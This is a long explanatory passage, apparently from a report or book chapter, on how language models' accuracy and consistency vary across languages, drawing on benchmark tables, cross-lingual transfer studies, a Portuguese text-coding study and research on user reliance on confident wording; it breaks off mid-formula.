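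A failure does a prospective user the same harm whether the question was hard or the model was weak, so the user only needs to know the failure rate on their own cases. A subject such as medicine is too broad a category for estimating that rate. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models only on patients' questions about breathing problems. The models answered many of the questions accurately and safely, but all three made major safety errors, particularly in acute and high-risk cases. The study restricts its findings to the prompts, model configurations, interfaces and period that it tested.

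## Are language models as accurate in other languages as in English?

A company in Lagos that runs the support chatbot may receive questions about the same duplicate charge in English, Yoruba and Igbo. If it tested the chatbot only in English, the other two languages are a domain shift, and the company needs to know how much the failure rate will rise. Developers publish some relevant figures in *system cards*, the reports on tests and risks that accompany new models. Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 compares models from three companies on Global MMLU, which has the MMLU exam questions in 42 languages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

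| Language | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| 15 high-resource languages, such as French and Japanese (average) | 91.6 | 93.1 | 91.5 |
| 14 mid-resource languages, such as Hindi and Greek (average) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| Nepali | 90.9 | 92.6 | 90.9 |
| Sinhala | 90.4 | 92.5 | 90.6 |
| Amharic | 89.3 | 91.0 | 89.1 |
| Swahili | 89.2 | 91.3 | 89.2 |
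| Kyrgyz | 88.9 | 88.1 | 89.7 |
| Hausa | 86.8 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Shona | 86.7 | 90.4 | 88.3 |
| Malagasy | 86.7 | 90.7 | 88.8 |
| Somali | 86.7 | 90.5 | 88.7 |
| Chichewa | 85.6 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| Yoruba | 84.4 | 88.4 | 83.8 |
| Igbo | 82.9 | 89.3 | 86.4 |

In *high-resource* languages, those with a great deal of digital text, all three models average within two points of their English scores. But Claude scores ten points lower in Igbo than in English, so its error rate is 2.4 times as high (17.1 percent compared with 7.1 percent).

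The weakest language is Igbo for Claude, Yoruba for GPT-5.4 and Kyrgyz for Gemini, although Gemini leads in every row except Kyrgyz. One model's accuracy in a language is therefore a poor guide to another's. Anthropic ran all the tests itself and excluded the small fraction of replies that its program could not read. It warns that multiple-choice questions may not capture fluency, grammar or cultural awareness.

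### Translated questions and local questions

A translated benchmark has the same questions in every language, so a low score cannot come from harder questions. Before adopting Global MMLU, Anthropic used a version of MMLU that professional translators had translated into 14 languages. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a multilingual test meant for more advanced models. *30-point English-Swahili performance gap with clear language family hierarchy* (2026), a set of research notes on the first version of that paper, reports that the best model scored 70.3 percent in English and 40.1 percent in Swahili. That model, Qwen2.5-72B, dates from 2024, so the 30-point gap is a historical result.

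Translated questions still cover the topics that their original writers chose. A Greek user is more likely to ask about Greek property law than about the American law in MMLU, and a model may be much less accurate on Greek law. *INCLUDE* (2024) and *MultiLoKo* test local knowledge with questions collected in each language. *INCLUDE* took questions in 44 languages from local academic and professional exams, tested 15 models on them, and found that performance on regional knowledge varied significantly between languages.

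*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) contains 500 questions of local interest for each of 31 languages. Human translators translated the non-English questions into English and the English questions into the other 30 languages, so a model can be tested on the same question in both. If a model answers a question about a Swedish town correctly in English but not in Swedish, it has the knowledge but cannot use it in Swedish. If it fails in both languages, it probably lacks the knowledge.

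Hupkes and Bogoychev tested 11 models and found that a question's language substantially affected performance. None of the models did well, and their scores differed widely between their best and worst languages. The best models' scores could also differ by more than 20 points between local questions and questions translated from English, which drastically changed how difficult some languages appeared.

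Local questions make it harder to compare a model's accuracy across languages. A model might score 85 percent on Greek exams and 75 percent on Korean ones because the Korean exams are harder or cover different subjects. *INCLUDE* acknowledges that difficulty can vary even within a language if the exams come from different sources. A tester needs translated questions to find out whether a model is worse in Korean than in Greek, but local questions are more useful for finding out how well it serves people in Korea.

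### How a test can mislead

A bad translation can leave a question with no right answer, or with one that differs from the answer key, so the model loses a point for the translator's mistake. Comparing several models' scores helps to limit how much of a gap such errors can explain. Gemini answered 89.3 percent of the Igbo questions correctly, five points below its English score. Unless Gemini got many faulty questions right by luck, translation errors cannot explain much more than five points of a good model's gap. Claude's gap in Igbo is ten points, so at least about half of it comes from Claude's own weaker performance in Igbo.

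Questions tied to one culture cause a different problem. *Global MMLU* (2024) found that 28 percent of MMLU questions require culturally sensitive knowledge, and that translated versions keep the original's bias towards Western knowledge and idioms. Professional and crowd-sourced annotators helped separate these questions from the culturally neutral ones, and models ranked differently on the two groups. The following invented results for 100 questions in one language show how this can happen.

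| | 72 neutral questions | 28 culture-bound questions | All 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 66 correct | 18 correct | 84 correct |
| Model B | 63 correct | 24 correct | 87 correct |

Model B leads on the whole test because it knows more about Western culture. Without the culture-bound questions, model A leads by 66 to 63. The company in Lagos would have reason to prefer model A if its customers never ask about Western culture. But they will ask about Nigerian banks and Nigerian law, which neither group of questions measures. *Global MMLU* recommends reporting both scores, but the company would still need local tests.

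Billing conversations, unlike multiple-choice tests, need a judge to grade them, and the judge may be less accurate in some languages than in others. Suppose the chatbot fails in 4 percent of English conversations and 6 percent of Yoruba ones. If a judge model detects 90 percent of the English failures but only half of the Yoruba ones, the measured failure rates will be 3.6 percent for English and 3 percent for Yoruba. The company would wrongly conclude that its service was better in Yoruba. The experts who check the judge's decisions therefore have to include Yoruba speakers.

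### Why accuracy falls

The usual explanation for lower accuracy in some languages is a shortage of training text. On a multilingual test of school mathematics run by Vals AI, a company that tests models, models did worst in Bengali, where the best score was 90.4 percent. Vals AI named an imbalance in training data as the likely cause but did not test this explanation. Outsiders can hardly test it, because developers seldom publish how much of their training text is in each language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, describes the training data only as a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic material.

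The results for Claude Opus 4.8 fit the explanation that accuracy depends on how much text is available in a language. Swahili, Shona and Chichewa are related languages that all use the Latin alphabet, but Swahili has far more written text. Claude scores 89.2 percent in Swahili, 86.7 in Shona and 85.6 in Chichewa. Accuracy does not seem to rise in proportion to the amount of text, however. Claude's averages for high-resource and mid-resource languages are only 0.2 points apart, while its average for low-resource languages is four points lower, so more text may make little difference once a model has enough.

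How much accuracy drops outside English also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, scored 1.6 points below Claude Opus 4.7 in English but 9.4 points below it in Igbo. A stronger model may make better use of the little Igbo text available, or transfer more of what it learned from other languages. The two models may also have had different training data, so the cause cannot be determined from this comparison.

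Script is a less convincing cause for current models. The seven languages in which Claude Opus 4.8 did worst all use the Latin alphabet. Amharic, Sinhala and Nepali, which do not, are all above 89 percent. Older models did have great difficulty with Amharic. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI reported results on translated school science questions, most of which have four options:

| Model | English | Swahili | Yoruba | Amharic |
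|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3 % | 62.1 % | 27.3 % | 6.1 % |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 % | 83.5 % | 31.7 % | 27.4 % |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 % | 86.5 % | 65.8 % | 71.4 % |

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6.1 percent in Amharic, so far below chance that it probably often gave no usable answer. But it also scored close to chance in Yoruba, which uses Latin letters, and GPT-4o scored higher in Amharic than in Yoruba.

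Distance from English does not explain much either, at least for languages with plentiful text. German is closely related to English and Japanese is unrelated to it, but Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September 2026, reaches 99.1 percent of its English score in German and 99.2 percent in Japanese. Distance could still matter where text is scarce, because knowledge may transfer more easily between similar languages. Testing this would require comparing languages that have equally little text but differ in their distance from English.

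### One sentence in two languages

Another possible cause is how a program divides text into tokens. Many developers build their token vocabulary by *byte-pair encoding*. The program starts with single bytes, the small units in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. Common words therefore become single tokens, while rare ones remain split into several.

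In the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and an Amharic letter, which normally stands for a consonant and its vowel, takes three. "The bill is wrong" has 14 letters and three spaces, or 17 bytes. The Amharic translation, ሂሳቡ ስህተት ነው, has nine letters and two spaces, or 29 bytes. The number of tokens depends on how far the tokenizer joins these bytes into longer units.

| Tokens in the vocabulary | English sentence | Amharic sentence |
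|---|---|---|
| Single bytes only | 17 tokens | 29 tokens |
| Single letters | 17 tokens | 11 tokens |
| Whole words, each with the space before it | 4 tokens | 3 tokens |

With whole words in the vocabulary, Amharic needs fewer tokens than English, so it isn't inherently longer. But if the sample is nearly all English, the program will make "The", " bill", " is" and " wrong" each a single token long before it does the same for the Amharic words. The English sentence then takes four tokens and the Amharic one between 11 and 29. These vocabularies are simplified, and a real one will usually also contain some longer pieces of Amharic.

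Providers commonly charge by the token, so a sentence that takes 11 tokens in one language and four in another costs nearly three times as much in the first. The extra tokens also fill more of the space the model has for a conversation. Their effect on accuracy is harder to establish, because a language with little text in the sample used to build the vocabulary usually has little in the training data too. Training models on the same text with different vocabularies could separate the two causes.

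### Is the gap closing?

The accuracy gap between English and other languages is closing quickly on translated exam questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for developers, gives each model's scores as a percentage of its own English score. The table below combines the page's figures from November 2026 with those from its October 2025 and June 2026 versions. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, was released on 9 November 2026, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

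| Model | Spanish | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 94.6 | 72.9 | 64.7 | 46.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.4 | 90.4 | 78.3 | 52.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.1 | 95.7 | 89.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

The models numbered 5.2 and above took Global MMLU and the others took the older translated test, so the change of test could explain some of the improvement. The gap has also narrowed on Global MMLU alone. In Yoruba, Claude Opus 4.8 reached about 91 percent of its English score and Opus 5.5 reached 96.3 percent, though Opus 5.5 may have used more computation per question.

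Percentages of the English score make the early gaps look smaller than they were, because a model can guess. In Anthropic's *Multilingual Support*, a still older version of the page, Claude Haiku 3.5 has 81.5 percent in English and 37.6 percent in Yoruba. Assume that the model either knows an answer or picks one of four options at random. If it knows a share k of the answers, its score s is k + (1 − k)/4, and therefore

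k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

This gives 75 percent for English and 17 percent for Yoruba. The estimate for Yoruba is therefore 22 percent of the estimate for English, not 46 percent.

The newest gaps are so small that the scoring rules matter. Anthropic leaves out questions that its safety filters blocked or that went unanswered, up to 1.7 percent of the questions for any one score. Fable 5.2's shortfall in Yoruba is 1.5 percent. If the model left more questions unanswered in Yoruba than in English, counting those as failures, as a customer would, could make the gap about twice as large.

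The November page also shows only 15 of the 42 languages. It includes Swahili and Yoruba but none of the ten other low-resource languages in the May table, so it has no figure for Igbo, which was Claude's weakest. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0 percent over all 42 languages, but its score in any one language could be far below that. A model with 94.5 percent in 41 languages and 73.5 percent in the last one would have the same average.

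It is less clear whether models are catching up on local knowledge. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.6 percent on *INCLUDE* and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.7 percent, but these are also averages over many languages and may hide the kind of differences that Hupkes and Bogoychev found in older models.

### Dialects, mixed messages and languages without a test

A row labelled "Arabic" covers people who speak quite differently in Morocco, Egypt and Iraq. Exam questions are normally in the formal written language, which few people use for everyday matters. Anthropic's table specifies Brazilian Portuguese and gives no figure for the Portuguese of Portugal or Angola. These tests don't measure how much accuracy falls in a dialect, so high scores in the standard language don't show that a model is accurate in its dialects.

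Messages that mix languages or use a non-native script are a similar case. A customer in Lagos may start in English and finish in Yoruba, and one in Delhi may type Hindi in Latin letters. Anthropic advises developers to submit text in its native script for the best results, so script is a kind of operating condition, but a chatbot's customers are unlikely to know this. Yoruba writers also often leave out tone marks, even though these distinguish *ọkọ* (husband), *ọkọ̀* (vehicle) and *ọkọ́* (hoe). A translated exam with every mark in place will not measure the model's accuracy without them.

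The benchmarks above leave out most languages. *Global MMLU*, *INCLUDE* and *MultiLoKo* cover 42, 44 and 31 languages, so together they cover at most 117 of the world's roughly 7,000. Researchers sometimes add others. *LAG-MMLU* (2025) tests models in Latvian and in Giriama, a language of the Kenyan coast, and argues that a lack of good benchmarks has kept research focused on a few widely spoken languages. Untested languages tend to be those with the least text, and results from tested languages suggest that models are most likely to make errors in them.

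### What a specification could state

Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, ask providers to report which languages they support and how well their models perform in each. For each language tested, a specification could give the error rate, the test, the model version and the form of the language, such as standard written Yoruba with tone marks. It should give the error rate as well as the percentage of the English score, because a score in Igbo that is 89 percent of the English score corresponds to an error rate 2.4 times as high as in English.

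A company also needs separate figures for each language in its own service. Suppose 95 percent of its customers write in English, with a serious failure rate of 2 percent, and 5 percent write in Yoruba, with a rate of 10 percent. The chatbot's true overall rate is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 10, or 2.4 percent, which meets Zhao's limit of 2.5 percent even though one in ten Yoruba conversations fails seriously.

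The company would therefore need 119 conversations without a serious failure in each language to satisfy this limit, or 2,380 conversations for 20 languages. It would also have to allow for luck, because if the true rate were 2.5 percent in every language, there would be about a 64 percent chance that at least one of the 20 passed. Exam scores cannot replace these tests. Claude Opus 4.8 made 2.2 times as many errors in Yoruba as in English on Global MMLU, but nobody knows whether the same ratio holds for billing disputes.

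A specification can't honestly give an error rate for a language that hasn't been measured. Anthropic's page says that Claude is capable in many languages outside its table and advises developers to test the ones they need. Like Roche's altitude figure, the table shows only how far testing went. A user at 3,200 metres at least knows that they are just outside Roche's tested range, but languages can't be ordered the way altitudes can. A good result in Swahili did not guarantee an equally good one in Chichewa.

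A company can also translate messages into English, let the model answer in English, and translate the reply back. If each translation preserves the meaning 97 percent of the time and the model is right in 98 percent of English cases, the whole process succeeds in at least 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.97, or 92.2 percent, of cases, provided the errors are independent. That is more accurate than asking the model directly in the customer's language if its direct answers are right 85 percent of the time, but less accurate if they are right 95 percent of the time. The company has to test the model in the customer's language to find out which applies. If it cannot run that test, it can list the languages that the chatbot supports and pass messages in other languages to staff.

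## Does a model give the same answer in every language?

A model can be equally accurate in two languages and still give many different answers. Suppose the support chatbot in Lagos is tested on the same 100 questions in English and Yoruba, and answers 80 correctly in each language. If it fails the same 20 questions in both, it is right in both languages on 80. If it fails a different 20 in each, it is right in both languages on only 60, and right in only one language on the other 40. If the failures are independent, the expected number of questions it answers correctly in both languages is 0.8 × 0.8 × 100, or 64.

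*Cross-lingual consistency* is the agreement between a model's answers to the same question in different languages. Measuring it lets a company detect errors without an answer key, as comparing two wordings of a question does, because replies that contradict each other can't all be right. If the English and Yoruba replies contradict each other on 20 of 100 questions that each have one right answer, at least 20 of the 200 replies are wrong, an average error rate of at least 10 percent.

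### Comparing rankings

In 2020, Jiang and colleagues measured consistency between two languages by dividing the number of questions a model answers correctly in both by the number it answers correctly in at least one. If a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in each language, the result is between 60/100 and 80/80, or 0.6 and 1. But if it answered only 20 correctly in one of them, such as Yoruba, the result could not exceed 20/80, or 0.25, so the measure depends on accuracy as well as consistency.

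Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, designed a measure called *RankC* to separate the two. They gave models sentences with a blank, such as "Steve Jobs worked for ...", and a list of about ten candidates to fill it. In each language, they ranked the candidates by the probability the model gave them. P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two rankings have in common. For N candidates, the score for one question is

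RankC = Σ_j w_j × P@j, where w_j = e^(N−j) / Σ_k e^(N−k)

Each weight is about 37 percent of the one before, so the top of the ranking counts most. Qi and colleagues give an example with three candidates for the original language of *The Godfather*:

| j | Top j in English | Top j in Spanish | P@j | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Italian | Italian | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Italian, English | Italian, Russian | 0.5 | 0.24 |
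| 3 | all three | all three | 1 | 0.09 |

The score is 0.67 + 0.12 + 0.09, or 0.88. The film's original language is English, so the model's top-ranked answer is wrong in both languages, but the agreement still raises the RankC score.

The three main models in the study had average consistency scores of 25 to 32 percent across pairs of 17 languages. If a model ranks the same candidate first in both languages, that candidate also counts as a match in every longer list, so the score for the question is at least 79 percent. With an average of 32 percent, the first choices can therefore have matched on at most about two in five questions. Larger models were hardly more consistent. As BLOOM, an open multilingual model, grew from 560 million to 3 billion weights, its accuracy rose from 21.1 to 26.0 percent, but its consistency rose only from 23.1 to 25.2 percent.

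Qi and colleagues altered BLOOM's weights so that, in English, it ranked Microsoft above Apple as Steve Jobs's employer. The change carried over to Spanish and Vietnamese, whose RankC scores with English were about 50, but not to Hungarian and Greek, whose scores were about 25. They tested only a few facts, and BLOOM is now old, but developers who correct an error in English still have to check whether the correction carries over to other languages.

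Researchers still use RankC, for example in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) and *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). But RankC requires the model's probabilities, which the leading commercial services do not provide, so testers of those services have to compare written answers.

### Facts from one language's Wikipedia

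A model may have learned a famous fact separately in many languages, which makes it look consistent on general knowledge. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) therefore built *ECLeKTic* to test facts that probably appeared mainly in one language in a model's training data. They searched the July 2023 Wikipedias in 12 languages for articles with no counterpart in the other 11, and had Google's Gemini write a question from the beginning of each. One question asks who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The answer, Tobias Meister, had an article only in the German Wikipedia. Human annotators checked the questions and their translations, which left 384 questions, each in 12 languages. Models had to answer from memory, without a web search.

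The *transfer score* is how often a model that answers a question correctly in the original language also answers it correctly in another. *Overall success* is the share of all cases in which both answers are right. Dividing overall success by the transfer score gives the accuracy in the original language, which is the first column below.

| Model | Right in the original language | Transfer score | Overall success |
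|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64 % | 65.0 % | 41.6 % |
| GPT-4o | 58 % | 67.0 % | 38.8 % |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 % | 60.8 % | 34.4 % |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 % | 40.3 % | 8.7 % |
| Olmo 2 7B | 9 % | 17.2 % | 1.6 % |

When the language changed, even the best of these models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, failed to recall about a third of the facts they had recalled before. The test assumes that a fact without a Wikipedia article in a language is also rare elsewhere in that language. A second set of questions, drawn from more popular articles, gave similar results. A model may also have trouble recalling facts in a given language, regardless of the language they come from. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) separates this problem from failed transfer between languages by also testing facts that do occur in the language of the question.

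To find the source of the failure, Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing help. Its overall success was 34.5 percent with the question alone, 41.4 percent when the prompt named the original language, and 47.4 percent when it also gave the article's title. Success rose to 94.3 percent when the prompt included the article text in the original language. The model could evidently read a passage in one language and answer in another, but it often failed to retrieve the fact from memory.

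Transfer was easier between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro carried over every German fact into Indonesian, an unrelated language that also uses the Latin alphabet, but only 23.5 percent of Portuguese facts into Japanese. The figures for single language pairs are uncertain because the samples are small, with only 16 questions coming from German, for example.

Scores have since risen. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reported overall success rates of 50.9 percent for GPT-5 and 51.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on *ECLeKTic* and two reasoning tests, and found that Gemini 3 Flash's scores fell the least when the language changed.

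Bajpai and colleagues also show that the transfer score partly measures something else. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time in German and half the time in Hebrew. Changing the language makes no difference, but on such questions the transfer score will be 50 percent. They therefore ask each question ten times in each language and fit a straight line through the results:

success rate in the other language = m × success rate in the original language

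A slope m of 1 means that no facts are lost across languages. OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS 20B and 120B have transfer scores of 53.5 and 61 percent, but m is about 0.82 for both. The larger model has learned more facts and loses about the same share of them.

By this measure, newer models have improved on reasoning tests. The median slope rose from 0.75 for older models to 0.93 for newer ones on translated exam questions, and from 0.90 to 0.97 on school mathematics. Bajpai and colleagues found no such improvement on *ECLeKTic*. The slopes have wide margins of error, though, and some of the test questions may have been in the newer models' training data. Bajpai and colleagues also consider recall from memory less important in practice, because models can often search the web. The support chatbot reads its policies from documents, so its task is closer to the test in which Gemini 2.0 Flash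 had the article text and still failed in nearly 6 percent of cases.

### Do models work through English?

One proposed explanation is that a model processes many languages through shared internal representations that lean towards English. A language model passes the numbers representing each token through a stack of layers, and normally converts only the last layer's output into a prediction of the next token. Researchers can apply the same conversion to an earlier layer's output to see which token it would have produced.

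In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tried to read the answer from each layer of Meta's Llama-2 models, using non-English prompts that had only one correct next token. The early layers gave no sensible answer. In the middle layers, the right word appeared, but its English version was more probable than the one in the prompt's language. If the answer to a French prompt was *fleur*, for example, the middle layers would give "flower" a higher probability. The word in the prompt's language became more probable only in the last layers.

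Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found a similar pattern for meaningful words in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They also tested *steering*, which means adding numbers to a layer to push the output in a chosen direction. Steering worked better when they calculated the numbers from English text, even if the input and output were in another language. This is stronger evidence than the readings alone, because it shows that the English-leaning representations affect what the model writes. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites several other studies that support the same conclusion.

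If a model works like this, it can make errors when converting the question into the shared representation or converting the answer back. According to Piratla and colleagues, one group traced inconsistent answers to the conversion back from English, and another found errors in both conversions.

A simple version of this explanation would be that the model translates the question into English, looks up the answer and translates it back. Several results count against it. Wendler and colleagues themselves describe the middle layers as a space of concepts that lies closer to English than to other languages, not as English text. Gemini 2.0 Flash had little difficulty putting an answer into another language when it had the article to read. And when Piratla and colleagues told models to translate the question into English before answering, overall success rose for three of five models but fell slightly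 for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. (Their text says that it rose for only two, which contradicts their table.)

Piratla and colleagues argue that most of the gap arises because answers vary more in the second language. One question, from an article only in the Hindi Wikipedia, asks when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was established, which was in 1992. When asked in another language, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave answers scattered widely around the right year. If it could not reach the fact from that language, its answers should have been guesses unrelated to 1992. In one comparison, its answers at the default temperature averaged 1991.7, with a standard deviation of 8.4 years. At a temperature of zero, it gave the same wrong answer, 1986, every time.

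They then asked each *ECLeKTic* question ten times in each language and compared the averaged answers. For about 90 percent of the questions, they could no longer tell the languages apart. This test is rather lenient because it measures distances between numerical summaries of the answers' meaning, so two similar wrong answers can pass. A user also gets one answer, not an average of ten. But the result suggests that a model often has some access to a fact in a language where it usually gets the answer wrong.

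Names seem to cause much of the accuracy loss in translated questions. When Piratla and colleagues kept names in their original spelling, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60 to 70 percent of the accuracy they had lost. This fits the effect of script in *ECLeKTic*, and may explain why the article's title helped. Adding translations of the question in five other languages also raised overall success, from 50.9 to 54.8 percent for GPT-5 and from 23.7 to 35.7 percent for DeepSeek's R1.

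A model can have representations that lean towards English and still give different answers in different languages, since imperfect conversion between those representations and the language of the prompt could cause the variation. Piratla and colleagues leave the cause open.

### A coding procedure moved into Portuguese

Social scientists use language models to sort large numbers of texts into categories, a task called coding. They usually check the model by measuring how often it agrees with human coders. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (Pita, 2026) tested whether a procedure calibrated in English still worked on texts in European Portuguese. It mainly studied AMALIA, a publicly funded model with 9 billion weights that Portugal released in July 2026.

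The models had to decide whether a post on the discussion site Reddit expresses a moral concern with authority. Mentioning a president is not enough, and neither is disagreeing with a policy. The writer has to take a stance on obedience or order, or judge whether someone is fit to hold power. In the direct procedure, the model reads the whole definition and answers yes or no. In the theory-based procedure, it answers separate questions, and a fixed rule combines the answers:

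authority = (D and (A₁ or A₂)) or A₃

- D: does the post refer to an authority or the social order?
- A₁: does it take a stance on obedience, deference or order?
- A₂: does it judge a power-holder's conduct, fitness or legitimacy?
- A₃: does it take a position on hierarchy, tradition or order as values?

Pita scored both procedures against the human codes with F₁, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). TP is the number of posts that both the model and the human coders label as authority, FP is the number that only the model labels that way, and FN is the number that only the coders do. The *recovery gap* is the direct score minus the theory-based score. If the gap is small, the steps in the theory are enough to reproduce the direct result.

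Pita changed the language of the posts and kept almost everything else fixed, including the 748 posts, their human codes, the English instructions, the rule and a temperature of zero. Two other models translated the posts and checked the translations without seeing the human codes, and a native speaker reviewed samples. Pita also ran AMALIA with the instructions translated into Portuguese.

| Model and instructions | Texts | Direct | Theory-based | Gap |
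|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, English | English | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, English | Portuguese | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, English | English | 0.697 | 0.643 | 0.054 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, English | Portuguese | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| AMALIA, Portuguese | Portuguese | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| AMALIA, English | Portuguese | 0.654 | 0.186 | 0.468 |

With Portuguese instructions, AMALIA did well by the usual standard, with a direct score within six points of the scores of models eight to thirteen times its size. But the theory-based procedure reproduced only about half of AMALIA's direct score.

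Agreement with human coders did not reveal the problem because it measures only whether the codes match, not how the model arrived at them. Posts that really are about authority often combine outrage with powerful people, so a model that responds to this combination will often be right. It will fail on a post that mentions a president but expresses outrage about something else. AMALIA's direct procedure found authority in 46 of the new test posts where the human coders had unanimously found none. A panel of AI readers attributed 36 of these errors to such shortcuts, including 14 to general moral outrage and 10 to the presence of an authority figure. The panel consisted of copies of one Claude model with opposing instructions. Its two readers agreed on only 63 percent of cases, and a third pass settled the rest.

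The gap may also exist because AMALIA is bad at answering the narrow questions, whatever it does in the direct procedure. With Portuguese instructions, it answered yes to D for only 17.9 percent of the new test posts, although human coders had marked about half of the whole collection as positive. Even if all of those yes answers were correct, the part of the rule that requires D could find only about a third of the positive posts. Pita accepts that the questions may be too fine-grained for a model of this size. Under either explanation, the calibration done on larger models did not transfer to AMALIA.

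Pita reports no result for AMALIA on the English posts, so the model's gap of 0.352 does not measure the effect of changing language. Llama's gap widened from 0.054 in English to 0.121 in Portuguese. Its theory-based score rose slightly, but its direct score rose more. A researcher who looked only at agreement would have concluded that Llama worked better in Portuguese. This comparison was exploratory and covers one category and one collection of posts, so it does not establish the general size of the language effect. GPT-OSS-120B's gap was small in both languages, which makes the translation an unlikely cause of AMALIA's failure.

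### The same confidence in different languages

People can act differently on the same answer depending on whether it begins with "I think" or "It's definitely". Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied such expressions of confidence in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 exam questions in each language and instructed them to include one of these expressions. Online workers who reported advanced proficiency in a language rated how strong GPT-4o's expressions were in that language.

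GPT-4o partly matched how speakers of each language express certainty. In Japanese, where speakers often hedge, 59 percent of its expressions of certainty were weak, while in Mandarin 80 percent were strong. Its strongly worded answers were wrong least often in English and most often in Mandarin, at 18 percent.

Rathi and colleagues then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three language pairs, English with French, German or Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they saw only the opening words of an answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The last column below is the product of the first two.

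| Language | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | Strongly worded answers that people relied on | Estimated reliance on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3 % | 66.3 % | 7.5 % |
| French | 16.0 % | 54.5 % | 8.7 % |
| German | 15.4 % | 61.9 % | 9.5 % |
| Japanese | 14.9 % | 78.9 % | 11.7 % |

Answers in French had a higher error rate than answers in Japanese but a lower estimated risk, because people relied less on strongly worded answers in French. The same bilingual people relied more in Japanese than in English on answers that expressed any confidence, even weak confidence. GPT-4o's more frequent hedging in Japanese therefore protected users less than an English speaker might expect.

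The last column is a rough estimate because it combines errors on exam questions with people's choices on geography questions. It applies only to strongly worded answers, which GPT-4o gave less often in Japanese. The models date from 2024, and they seldom express confidence unless a prompt asks for it. A company could use the method to test its own chatbot with speakers of each language it serves. Rathi and colleagues studied only languages with plentiful text, so their results give no estimate for Yoruba or Igbo.

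## Can anyone predict where a model will fail?

The owner of a glucose meter can check a thermometer before testing to see whether the printed error limits apply. A range of validity for a language model would be just as useful if people could tell, before relying on an answer, whether their case lies inside it. The model's tone is a poor guide, since up to 18 percent of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. Researchers have studied four other guides: people's own judgement, ratings of how demanding a question is, the length of the task, and a statistical rule for declining to answer.

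### What people expect after seeing a few answers

Most users have only their own judgement to predict where a model will fail. Someone who has seen the support chatbot explain a currency fee correctly will probably trust it with a late fee too. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes an online survey of this habit. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 responses on questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

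Most random pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged. The changes that did occur followed a pattern, and BERT, a small and old language model, learned to predict them from the text. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that had not, it told them apart 81 percent of the time. Its predictions also suggest that people learn more from failures than from successes, since the average predicted probability of a change was 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one.

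The models' errors do not follow the same pattern. Llama-2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It correctly tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but not in an almost identical one.

A better model can give worse results because people choose what to ask it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who recognises the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. If the same user concludes that the second model can do all mathematics and gives it all three kinds of problem in equal numbers, a third of the answers will be wrong.

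To look for this effect in eight real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's results. If b is the believed chance of a right answer, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for a question is

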